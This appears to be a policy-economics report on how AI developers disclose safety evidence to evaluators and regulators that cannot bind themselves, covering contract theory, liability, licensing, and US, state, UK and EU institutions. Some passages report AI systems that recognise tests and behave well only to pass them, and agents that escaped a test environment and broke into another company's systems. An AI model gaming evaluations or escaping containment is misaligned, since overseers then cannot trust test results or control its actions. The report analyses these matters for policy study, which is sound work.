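People in laboratory experiments hold back as the theory predicts. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* reports an experiment in which a principal could use what an agent's early actions revealed, and the two could not sign binding multi-period contracts. Ratchet effects were substantial when neither side had anyone else to deal with, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured the principals or the agents. In an experiment with a real work task, Depew and a co-author found that the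 ratchet effect returned when workers could communicate with one another. A small group of developers facing one regulator resembles the conditions in which the effect was strong, though neither experiment involved evidence that participants could disclose.

### Escape clauses

Real regulators seldom offer a separate contract for each type, and many offer one contract to everybody. Tangerås and Gick find that a principal that can write fewer contracts than there are types may gain by leaving part of the agreement open. It can do this with an escape clause, which lets the agent cancel the contract in specified circumstances and receive a new offer whose terms the principal hasn't promised.

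Suppose one developer in five is strong, and the evaluator can publish only one contract. It gets 0.5 from (1, 1), which everybody accepts, or 0.4 from (2, 4), which only the strong accept. It can do better by publishing (2, 3) and promising a new offer to any developer that invokes the escape clause. Weak developers invoke it, and the evaluator, which now knows they are weak, offers them (1, 1). A strong developer keeps 1 whether it invokes the clause or not, so it is willing to take the published contract. The evaluator averages 0.60, slightly less than the 0.625 it would get from the best menu of two contracts.

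In Tangerås and Gick's model, the clause always covers agents with high costs, who correspond to weak developers here. An agent that invokes the clause reveals information, so some high-cost agents understate their costs to avoid being identified. As a result, the principal makes at most two different new offers, however many cost levels the clause covers. A vague clause works almost as well as a detailed one when each cost level is unlikely.

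Swedish electricity law contains a clause of this kind. A network company can ask the regulator to raise its revenue cap during the regulatory period if circumstances warrant a substantial increase. The regulator then has to provide a modified cap, but the law doesn't set its level.

### When the evaluator distrusts its prior

The best menu in the two-type example depends on the evaluator's estimate that one developer in three is strong, but an error in that estimate does limited damage. The evaluator earns 1.5 from a strong developer and 0.375 from a weak one. Each is three quarters of what the evaluator would earn if it knew the developer's type, so it earns that fraction whatever the true share of strong developers. An error about θ can do more damage. If weak developers have θ = 0.9, scope 0.5 is worth only 0.45 to them, so they refuse a burden of 0.5, and the evaluator loses two thirds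 of its releases.

In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) study a designer that trusts its own estimates but needs approval from an authority that doesn't trust them. The authority approves only contracts that give it the highest possible payoff in the worst case. If only the distribution of costs is in doubt, the designer's best choice is Baron and Myerson's menu with an added requirement that every supplier deliver at least the amount that would be efficient for the supplier with the highest costs.

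In our example, the floor raises the weak developer's scope from 0.5 to 1, so the menu becomes (2, 3) and (1, 1). The evaluator would then get 0.5 instead of 0.375 if every developer turned out to be weak, but an average of 0.67 instead of 0.75 if its estimate was right. When the value of the good is also uncertain, the contracts for suppliers with intermediate costs may shrink instead.

A buyer may have no estimates, such as when the product is new or the technology is changing quickly. *Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) gives a simple rule for this case, in which the buyer pays the supplier a constant fraction of what the delivered quantity is worth to the buyer. Suppose a quantity *q* is worth 2√q, and the buyer pays half of that, √q. A supplier with a cost of 1 per unit chooses q = 1/4, which maximises √q − q, and the buyer keeps 0.5. The efficient quantity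 is 1, which gives a joint surplus of 1, so the buyer gets half of the efficient surplus. The buyer gets the same share at any other constant unit cost.

The best fraction to pay, and the share of the efficient surplus that it guarantees, depend on how strongly the buyer's demand responds to price. The guaranteed share is nearly 100 per cent when demand responds little, and falls to 1/e, about 37 per cent, when demand responds very strongly. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no other payment rule guarantees more, and that the result holds for every convex cost function.

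They also treat a seller who doesn't know what buyers will pay, which is closer to the evaluator's position. The best rule is then a constant mark-up over cost. In the two-type example, the evaluator demands a burden of twice the expected harm, so t = q². A developer of any type θ chooses scope θ/2, and the evaluator gets θ²/4 − θ²/8 = θ²/8, a quarter of the θ²/2 it would get if it knew the type. That averages 0.25, against 0.75 from the best menu, but the evaluator can use the rule without knowing which types exist or how common they are.

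### Evidence, commitment and the prior

In the two-type example, an evaluator that commits to an evidence rule in advance does as well as in the best disclosure equilibrium. It announces (1, 1) for any developer that proves it is weak and (2, 4) for all others, and gets 1.0. The table compares such rules with voluntary disclosure and menus.

| | Disclosure without commitment | Committed evidence rule | Menu of contracts |
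|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Hard evidence about the type, and an evaluator that is sceptical about what is missing | Hard evidence about the type | None about the type, but the evaluator must be able to observe scope and burden, and types must value scope differently |
| Commitment | None to a response | To the response to each disclosure, even after seeing it | To the chosen contract; over several periods, also to ignoring what the choice revealed |
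| Knowledge of the prior | None if every type discloses; needed when types share a message | None if every type has evidence; needed to set the response to silence when some have none | Needed for the best menu; not needed for a constant mark-up |
| Evaluator's average, one period | 0.75 to 1.00, if it can offer a menu after silence | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Evaluator's total, two equal periods | 2.00 if every weak developer discloses | 2.00 | 1.50 with lasting commitment, 1.42 without |

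## What do models written about AI developers add?

The theories so far describe sellers, suppliers and regulated firms, and this report has applied them to AI developers by analogy. A few recent papers model the developer directly. Most of them study related problems, such as a developer whose optimism the regulator can't see or one that bets on its own test results, and leave out the developer's choice of what evidence to show.

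### When the developer's secret is a belief

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer and a regulator who disagree about how much harm a new system will do to the public. The regulator doesn't know how optimistic the developer is. Use of the system in the first of two periods may reveal to everyone how harmful it is, and the regulator can still withdraw it in the second.

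A small version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose that releasing the system to everybody for one period is worth 10 to its users, and the developer collects all of it through the price. The system is either harmless or does 20 of harm to the public. If fewer people use it, the benefit and the harm shrink in proportion. The regulator thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the system is harmless, so it expects harm of 15 and a net loss of 5 from a full release. A trial on a share *m* of the population reveals the truth with probability √m, and a harmless system can then go to everyone in the second period, for a gain of 10. The regulator wants to maximise

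2.5√m − 5m,

which is largest at m = 1/16, a trial on about 6 per cent of the population.

Some developers put the chance that the system is harmless at 30 per cent, and others put it at 60 per cent. They bear none of the harm unless the regulator makes them pay for it. The table shows the share of the population to which each type of developer would release the system in the first period.

| Policy | Developer who thinks 30% | Developer who thinks 60% |
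|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for actual harm | 14% | 100% |
| Developer pays the harm that the regulator expects | 9% | 36% |
| Regulator caps the first release | 6% | 6% |

Liability for actual harm would work if both sides held the same belief. But the more optimistic developer expects to pay only 8 for a full release that earns 10, so it releases to everyone at once. Charging the regulator's own estimate of 15 prevents this, but the optimistic developer still makes the trial too big, because it expects the trial to go well and so values it more. To get a trial of the right size, the regulator would have to charge the pessimistic developer 16 and the optimistic one 22. It can't tell them apart, and both would claim to be pessimistic to get the lower rate.

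Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either permits a full release or limits it to a trial, and after seeing the results it approves the system or withdraws it. This limit works on every developer because each wants at least as many users as the regulator does. The regulator doesn't need to promise anything, because it chooses its policy afresh in each period and, once it has the results, wants to approve a harmless system and withdraw a harmful one.

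This seems to make both disclosure and commitment unnecessary, but only because the regulator treats the developer's optimism as an opinion that carries no information. Guerreiro and colleagues say that they are not studying how to extract hidden information, and that the trial does not sort developers by type. They expect liability for actual harm to work well where developers know much more than the regulator and the two otherwise roughly agree. If a developer's 60 per cent came from tests that the regulator had not seen, the regulator would want to see them, and the disclosure problem would return.

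Making the trial result public matters as much. Suppose the regulator thinks a system is 70 per cent likely to be harmless and so allows a full release. Half the time, use reveals whether the system is harmful, but only to the developer. A developer that learns its system is harmful says nothing. Of all developers, 50 per cent are then silent because they learned nothing and 15 per cent because they are hiding harm. About 46 per cent of the silent developers' systems are harmful, so the expected harm is 9.2, below the benefit of 10. The regulator therefore leaves them all on the market, including those it would have withdrawn had it seen the results.

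The developer also has nothing to decide before the regulator acts. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how novel to make the system, with more novelty bringing more uncertainty about harm. A regulator that decides afresh each time then fails to reach the best outcome, because the developer may choose the wrong level of novelty. This resembles the investment problem, where a binding promise from the evaluator was most valuable.

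Guerreiro and colleagues also describe a model by Callander and Li (2024) in which firms do know more than the regulator about what a technology will do. Competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information from them. Like the regulator, an established firm with profits to protect wants only innovations that improve on the status quo. A new entrant has no such profits to protect and pushes for approval whenever it would be profitable. An evaluator might therefore learn less from many competing developers than from one incumbent, which is a difficulty for anyone who also worries about monopoly.

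### Licences that work as bets

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026), the developer privately knows how its system performs. The regulator can test the system only from outside and on a limited sample, so a bad system may pass and a good one may fail. The regulator charges an entry fee and publishes a set of licences, each setting how much the developer can earn after each possible test result. A developer that enters and picks a licence is betting on its own system. The licences form a menu, but the payoffs now depend on test results that arrive after the developer chooses.

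Suppose a system has to be right more than 80 per cent of the time. A licence costs 80 and lets the developer earn 100 if the system answers one randomly drawn question correctly, and nothing otherwise. A developer whose system is right 90 per cent of the time expects to earn 90, which is more than the fee, so it enters, while a developer whose system is right 75 per cent of the time expects to earn only 75 and stays out. One question is a poor measure of accuracy, but it is enough here because the developer already knows how accurate its system is.

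Singh and colleagues ask which rules a regulator can enforce this way, so that every compliant developer gains by entering and no other developer does. They prove that a rule can be enforced this way exactly when the set of non-compliant systems, each described by the test results it tends to produce, is closed and convex. Convexity means that switching at random between two non-compliant systems always gives another non-compliant one.

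A rule about two groups of users can break this condition. Suppose a system must be right more than 80 per cent of the time for each group. System G is right 95 per cent of the time for the first group and 70 per cent for the second, and system H is the reverse. Neither complies alone, but if the developer tosses a coin to send each question to G or H, the combined system is right 82.5 per cent of the time for both groups and complies.

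The value of a licence to this mixture is the average of its values to G and H. If no licence is worth the fee to either of them, none is worth the fee to the mixture, or to an honest single system that is right 82.5 per cent of the time for each group, since that system's results look the same as the mixture's. The regulator must therefore either let in at least one of G and H or shut out systems that obey the rule. With the licence above, G and H both expect 82.5 and enter.

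Suppose the rule instead requires a system to exceed 80 per cent for at least one group, as might suit specialised tools. A mixture of two systems that miss the threshold for both groups also misses it for both, so the condition holds. The regulator can offer two licences, each for a fee of 80. One pays 200 for a correct answer to a user from the first group and nothing otherwise, and the other does the same for the second group. Developers take the licence for a group they serve well, and those that serve neither group well take none.

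Checklists tend to fail the test, because missing any one item makes a system non-compliant. A regulator can respond by also banning every mixture of non-compliant systems, but it then loses some developers that comply. The requirement that the set be closed matters less in practice. It means the regulator can enforce "more than 80 per cent" but not "at least 80 per cent", because if a licence isn't worth the fee for any system below 80, it can't be worth more than the fee for a system at exactly 80.

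The bet deters developers with non-compliant systems only if the regulator is bound to enforce it even against compliant developers that fail the test. If the menu works, only compliant developers enter, so the regulator can infer that any developer that fails was unlucky, and would rather let it sell its system. But if developers expected that leniency, the one at 75 per cent would enter too.

### Audit or liability

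The economist Roland Fryer proposes a simpler menu in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2026. Because the regulator cannot observe a developer's true costs, motives and daily conduct, he suggests two tracks. On one, the developer opens itself fully to a certified auditor and gets light rules in return. On the other, it reveals nothing but is strictly liable, so it pays for the harm it causes even if it took every care.

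The proposal is informal, but an example can illustrate what it would require. Suppose the expected harm is 3 from a safe system and 10 from a risky one, and developers on the liability track pay that amount. The audit track costs 2, plus a fine of 10 if the auditor judges the system risky. To keep risky developers away from the audit, the auditor must catch at least 80 per cent of them. For safe developers to choose it, the auditor must wrongly fail no more than 10 per cent of them. A different fine would change both percentages, but the auditor would still have to be at least eight times as likely to fail a risky system as a safe one. I doubt that today's AI auditors could show that they meet this standard for rare, severe harms.

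Liability also has to be large enough to make safe and risky developers choose differently. Suppose the harm is 100 and happens with probability 3 per cent for a safe system and 10 per cent for a risky one, but no developer can pay more than 50. The expected cost of the liability track is then 1.5 for the safe type and 5 for the risky type. Both types choose it over an audit that costs at least 2, so the regulator learns nothing from their choice.

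Fryer's liability track has an advantage over voluntary disclosure, since the regulator doesn't have to interpret the developer's silence. The developer pays for harm that happens, whatever anyone believed beforehand. But if the menu works, choosing liability reveals that a system is risky, and the regulator will then want to restrict it as well. Unless something stops the regulator from doing so, risky developers have a reason to choose the audit instead, hoping to pass.

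### Warnings between rival laboratories

Sometimes a laboratory wants others to believe bad news. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning may suspect that its rival has exaggerated it to get ahead.

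*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* has two main results. The first is a "hysteresis trap", in which laboratories are so afraid of losing their position that they set too high a risk threshold for acting, and even compelling warnings lead to no joint action. The second is that selectively showing evidence to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in it. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently.

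The second result fits the general theory quite well. Like Milgrom's buyer, a rival shown the three most alarming results out of ten can assume that the other seven were no more alarming than the mildest of the three. To make this correction, the rival must know that there were ten results. It must also be able to check the three it was shown, which is hard without access to the system that produced them. For a competitor, evidence that a regulator could verify by rerunning a test may be little better than cheap talk.

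A rival may believe the warning and still be unwilling to stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two racing firms observe each other's progress and can't restart once they stop. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes what appear to be results from the same model. In these results, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust between the firms is low. When trust is intermediate, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. So good information about a rival doesn't determine the outcome here either, though the firms in this model observe each other's conduct without either choosing to disclose it.

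### When the AI system is the party being tested

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), a position paper by Vojtěch Kovařík and co-authors, treats the AI system under test as a strategic party. They see a lot of room for game-theoretic work on AI evaluations, and suggest using game theory to examine safety cases that rest on evaluation results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

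Such models can be used to measure how much a test reduces the need for commitment. Suppose an AI system receives a payoff of 4 if people deploy it and it behaves well, 10 if they deploy it and it misbehaves, and 0 if they don't deploy it. Without a test, it will behave well only if it faces a binding penalty of at least 6 for misbehaving. If a test catches half of the systems that would misbehave and stops their deployment, a penalty of 2 is enough, because the expected payoff from misbehaving is then half of 8, or 4. If the test catches 60 per cent, no penalty is needed.

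However, the evaluator must now be able to commit too. If every system behaves well, testing never finds anything, and the evaluator would rather not spend resources on it. A system that can predict this has no reason to behave well. With testing, a weaker promise from the tested party is enough, but only if the evaluator can be relied on to test and to act on the result.

An AI system can also be the one holding the evidence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) studies an informed AI that advises in a contest between a defender and an attacker and can't commit to what it will reveal. Even an AI that shares the defender's aims may leave the defender worse off, because the attacker takes into account how the AI would communicate. If the AI could prove to the attacker that the defences were strong, for example, the attacker would infer from its silence that they were weak.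 This is ordinary unravelling, except that the side with the evidence would prefer to be unable to prove anything.

### Disclosure to an uncommitted evaluator

There appears to be no published model in which an AI developer chooses what safety evidence to show to an evaluator that then sets a requirement without having promised anything. The nearest work has a different audience or a different order of moves:

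- *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the unravelling argument to AI firms and their users, and finds that firms with many users gain more from looking trustworthy than from giving them evidence to check.
- *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) is about suppliers and buyers, and notes that suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks.
- In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator does set safety requirements for AI developers, but it sets them before the developers act.

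How much of the general theory applies depends on what the evaluator wants. Suppose only the developer knows how dangerous its system is, and this danger, δ, is uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose also that the evaluator wants safeguards that match the danger and no more, and that every developer can provide them. Developers with safer systems then gain by proving it, just as they do with an assessor, so the existing unravelling proofs apply even though the evaluator sets a requirement.

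The running example's many equilibria depend on the evaluator wanting as much as the developer can bear. Harm to third parties doesn't by itself change this. If every release does known damage of 0.2, the evaluator gets *a* − 0.2 from a release and demands 0.6 after silence. Brackets still work if the lower end of each is half as far from 0.2 as the upper end: 0.6 to 1, then 0.4 to 0.6, then 0.3 to 0.4, and so on. Developers with *v* below 0.2 can't release, because the evaluator would rather have no release than one under a requirement they could bear.

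A real safety evaluator is probably somewhere in between. Suppose *v* and δ are both hidden. The evaluator wants safeguards that match δ but would settle for *v* if the developer can't bear that much, so when it knows both, it demands the smaller. Every developer still prefers a lighter requirement, so a sceptical evaluator can attribute any message to whichever possible type would face the heaviest requirement. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium here too.

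It is an open question whether other equilibria exist and what payoffs they give. Ali and colleagues' theorem, that disclosure can come close to every achievable pair of payoffs, requires that developers never lose from the evaluator's uncertainty. A developer with v = 0.9 and δ = 0.1 keeps 0.8 if the evaluator knows everything, but only 0.4 if it sends the same message as other developers and that message brings a requirement of 1/2, so it wants to give full proof. A developer with v = 0.3 and δ = 0.9 keeps nothing after full proof, so it has no reason to separate itself from the others. Neither the unravelling proof nor the theorem covers a population that contains both kinds of developer.

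Test results may also be weaker evidence than the theory assumes. Suppose half of all systems are dangerous. Safe systems always pass a test, while dangerous ones recognise it half the time and pass by behaving well, and otherwise fail. Unravelling still leads developers to disclose every result that the evaluator knows exists, but a pass raises the probability that a system is safe only from one half to two thirds.

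Disclosing some safety evidence would teach attackers how to misuse the system, and this harm may be greatest for the most dangerous systems. Bertomeu and colleagues let the cost of disclosure depend on the underlying fact, so their framework can describe this problem for an assessor. Nobody seems to have modeled it for an evaluator that sets requirements.

Competition between developers causes more trouble for the theory. Ben-Porath and colleagues' result that the evaluator gains nothing from being able to commit assumes that each developer cares only about its own type and the evaluator's decision. A developer in a race also cares what its rivals learn. In the running example, a developer may well give up the small gain from proving its bracket if the same proof would show a competitor how close the developer is to release.

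## Can the bodies that evaluate AI developers bind themselves?

The theory assumes an evaluator that cannot commit to leniency or to a threat it would later rather drop. Laws and contracts may bind real evaluators to some degree. They might let an evaluator credibly refuse or restrict a release, or credibly promise not to use a developer's disclosures against it. As of December 2026, no body that evaluates the leading AI developers can clearly do both.

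| Body | Power over a release | Protection for what a developer discloses |
|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | none of its own | secrecy towards competitors |
| US executive branch | export controls, on disputed legal grounds | unpublished terms |
| California, New York and Illinois | none | varies by state; some secrecy |
| UK AI Security Institute | none | secrecy by agreement |
| European Commission | can restrict or recall a model | secrecy, but not immunity |
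| Private evaluators | none | contract, within limits set by the courts |

### The American government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), tests models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. CAISSI can't stop a release. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for its staff to reveal a company's secrets without legal authority, which gives developers some protection from competitors.

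Developers have less protection from the rest of the government. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Without published reports, it is harder for a developer to see how the centre has treated others that cooperated.

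Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This access is subject to confidentiality, "use, and nondisclosure requirements", so the framework could limit what agencies do with the information. But by its terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

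Outsiders cannot check whether the framework contains such a limit. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework in August without releasing it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 13 October. Li's result about hidden commitment power applies here. A promise does little to reassure a developer that cannot tell how binding the promise is.

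Under the order, nothing in the section on the framework authorises a mandatory licensing scheme, and agencies keep their other legal powers. Ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took both models offline to comply. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

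The legal basis for such restrictions is weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit for them, and an article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any permit scheme that no statute authorized. Still, a developer can lose weeks of sales before a court rules. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a senior official in the administration's AI task force, has said it will probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate".

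The executive branch can make a credible threat, but a developer can't know what evidence would satisfy it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified threshold for a "covered" model and judges models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this combination of roles. The equilibria in the running example depend on developers and the evaluator having the same expectations about how the evaluator will read each message, and a secret threshold makes those shared expectations much harder to form.

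The theory concerns an evaluator who cannot commit, and the White House accord of September 2026 does little to change that because its promises come from developers. Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and AP found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

Of two proposals in Congress, the House FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The other, a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, is narrower, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and could do so only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to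 come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

Such a law would bind the government in both directions, making a suspension easier to defend in court when the danger is extreme and letting a developer reveal a lesser danger without risking one. But the company that drafted these thresholds would be subject to them. The law would also prevent an evaluator from holding back a model that threatened ten deaths.

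### The states

The California and New York laws require developers to disclose information about their most capable models but don't let regulators halt deployment or demand substantive safeguards (Just Security, *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*). New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois goes further on verification by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*).

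California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so competitors can't get them that way. The state's emergency office can still pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, including other regulators.

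Some state laws restrict what an agency may pass on from developers' assessments of their internal models. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that the information is of little use if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. That is true, but the same restriction may make developers more candid, since the agency cannot hand their reports to someone with the power to act on them.

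### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. It has described itself as a secondary check rather than a regulator, and leaves release decisions to the developers. It makes no demands of developers, so they have little reason to fear that a candid disclosure will lead to stricter ones. However, it can publish unfavourable findings, which other governments and customers can act on.

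The European Commission has much more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and ask the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

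The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets, but it doesn't stop the Commission from using a provider's own documents to enforce the Act. Article 78(5) also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena hope the United States will benefit from this sharing, but evidence that a developer gives the Commission may also reach a government with different aims.

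As Just Security notes, the Act and its guidance don't specify how far a provider must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. The Commission can therefore decide much of what it will require after seeing the evidence, as the requirement-setter does in the running example.

Article 93 of the Act offers a partial remedy. Before asking for measures, the Commission may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is the closest these laws come to a promise to stop asking for more. But it comes after the provider has revealed enough for the Commission to be considering action, so it does little to encourage the first disclosure.

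### Evaluators whom the developer invites

Developers also invite private evaluators. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, placed a staff member with Anthropic for three weeks to attack the company's systems for monitoring AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting more.

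A private evaluator can sign a contract limiting how it uses what it sees, a stronger commitment than most public bodies offer, but it can't promise to defy a court. Charnock and colleagues report that developers may fear the legal consequences if an assessment uncovers wrongdoing. Their paper recommends clear procedures for legally required disclosures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal safe harbours for good-faith auditing, provided that auditors follow established practices.

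These evaluators have no power over release. Brundage and colleagues found that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment that uses non-public information. Developers can also hold back a model whatever an evaluator thinks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in late November to develop new protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay.

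### Has disclosure led to harsher treatment?

If evaluators exploit disclosures, developers that reveal more should fare worse. Two episodes from 2026 that seem to show this are not good evidence for it.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws may not have required OpenAI to report this. The laws define four kinds of critical safety incident, and three involve actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which would be hard to establish here.

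In September, news emerged that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure can't have caused it. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI after the disclosure, but its subject was the breach, which Hugging Face had already made public. OpenAI might have faced worse consequences if someone else had traced the attack to its agents.

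Arnold and Llerena expect that as long as reporting remains mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. This is plausible but hard to test, because a fair comparison would need a developer that hid a similar incident, and outsiders can't identify one that hid it successfully.

The second episode began when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could exploit. O'Brien reports that officials then grew more concerned, and that some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for the tighter scrutiny. The export controls came about two months later, but a report from Amazon about a way around the safeguards apparently prompted them, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic had also been in an open dispute with the Defense Department since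 February. The warning may have contributed to the restrictions, but we can't separate its effect from these other causes.

The restrictions on OpenAI's model in the same month suggest a downside of disclosure that the basic theory leaves out. When developers build similar systems, the government also learns about rivals' systems from one developer's warning. A developer that discloses a danger may therefore bring restrictions on the whole industry, which might make it less reluctant to disclose and its rivals more eager for it to stay silent.

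### Why suppliers say they reveal little

Better evidence about suppliers' motives comes from public procurement. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to complete. They interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, and examined 39 completed forms.

The vendors described the purpose of their products much more fully than how they had built or tested them. Sixteen of the 39 forms received the highest of three scores for intended use and its limits, while 22 received the lowest for training data. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, though 18 of those named a type of measure. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset.

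Vendors gave several reasons:

- **Competitors.** Public-records laws could put a vendor's answers into rivals' hands, and some vendors regarded their methods as their main advantage.
- **Legal risk.** Vendors worried about how others might use their written statements, especially smaller firms without much legal support.
- **Marketing.** The coalition behind the form publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors used them to attract customers.
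- **Missing information.** Many vendors build on another company's model and don't know what data that company used.

The last reason matches Dye's model, since vendors that have the information can hide among those that lack it.

The vendors' reasons don't fit the hold-up problem or the ratchet effect nearly as well. They mainly feared competitors and lawsuits, not that a city would read a candid answer and then demand more. Large AI developers might still fear such demands, because the study's vendors came from firms with at most 200 employees, and a regulator has more power over a developer than a city buying software has over a supplier.

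One official said a vendor answered openly, if imperfectly, because it felt safe in the relationship and knew the questions were not a trap. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms work better for starting a conversation than for assessing quality. One case isn't enough to establish that reassuring vendors makes them candid, but regulators in other fields have tried to provide such reassurance through formal rules.

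### Immunity for pilots who report mistakes

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates them, created the programme in 1975. It soon handed the job of collecting reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns.

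A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the programme excludes. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source and record it. Under the FAA's published terms, though, it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
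- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA gains from its promise not to punish people who report mistakes, unlike an assessor that promises to ignore bad results, because it can also use the reports to prevent harm elsewhere. Suppose preventing that harm is worth 5 to a regulator, and punishing the person who reported is worth 1. A regulator that can't commit would do both if it received the report, and get 6. People foresee this and don't report mistakes that nobody else noticed, so the regulator gets nothing. If it binds itself not to punish, it receives the report and gets 5.

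The federal government already asks AI developers for reports of this kind. In October 2026, three agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that break their operators' limits. The practices also cover near-misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines as events that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies ask developers to share details with CAISSI and an NSA centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

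This arrangement lacks the separation the aviation system relies on. The NSA's director also decides which models count as covered, so a near-miss report could go to the same agency that will judge the developer's next model. It would be better to send such reports to a body without these powers.

Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers, so anyone in the industry could probably guess which one had sent a detailed report. The aviation exceptions would also exclude the most serious cases. An AI reporting program with the same exceptions might not cover the Hugging Face breach, which harmed an outside company and may raise questions of criminal law. It would cover a case in which an agent escaped from its test environment but the developer stopped it before it reached anyone else.

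### Agreeing in advance what a trial must show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a different promise through its special protocol assessment, which lets a drug company submit the plan for a major trial before starting it. The agency aims to respond to the company within 45 days. If they agree on the trial's design and size, including what it will measure and how the company will analyse the results, they put the agreement in writing.

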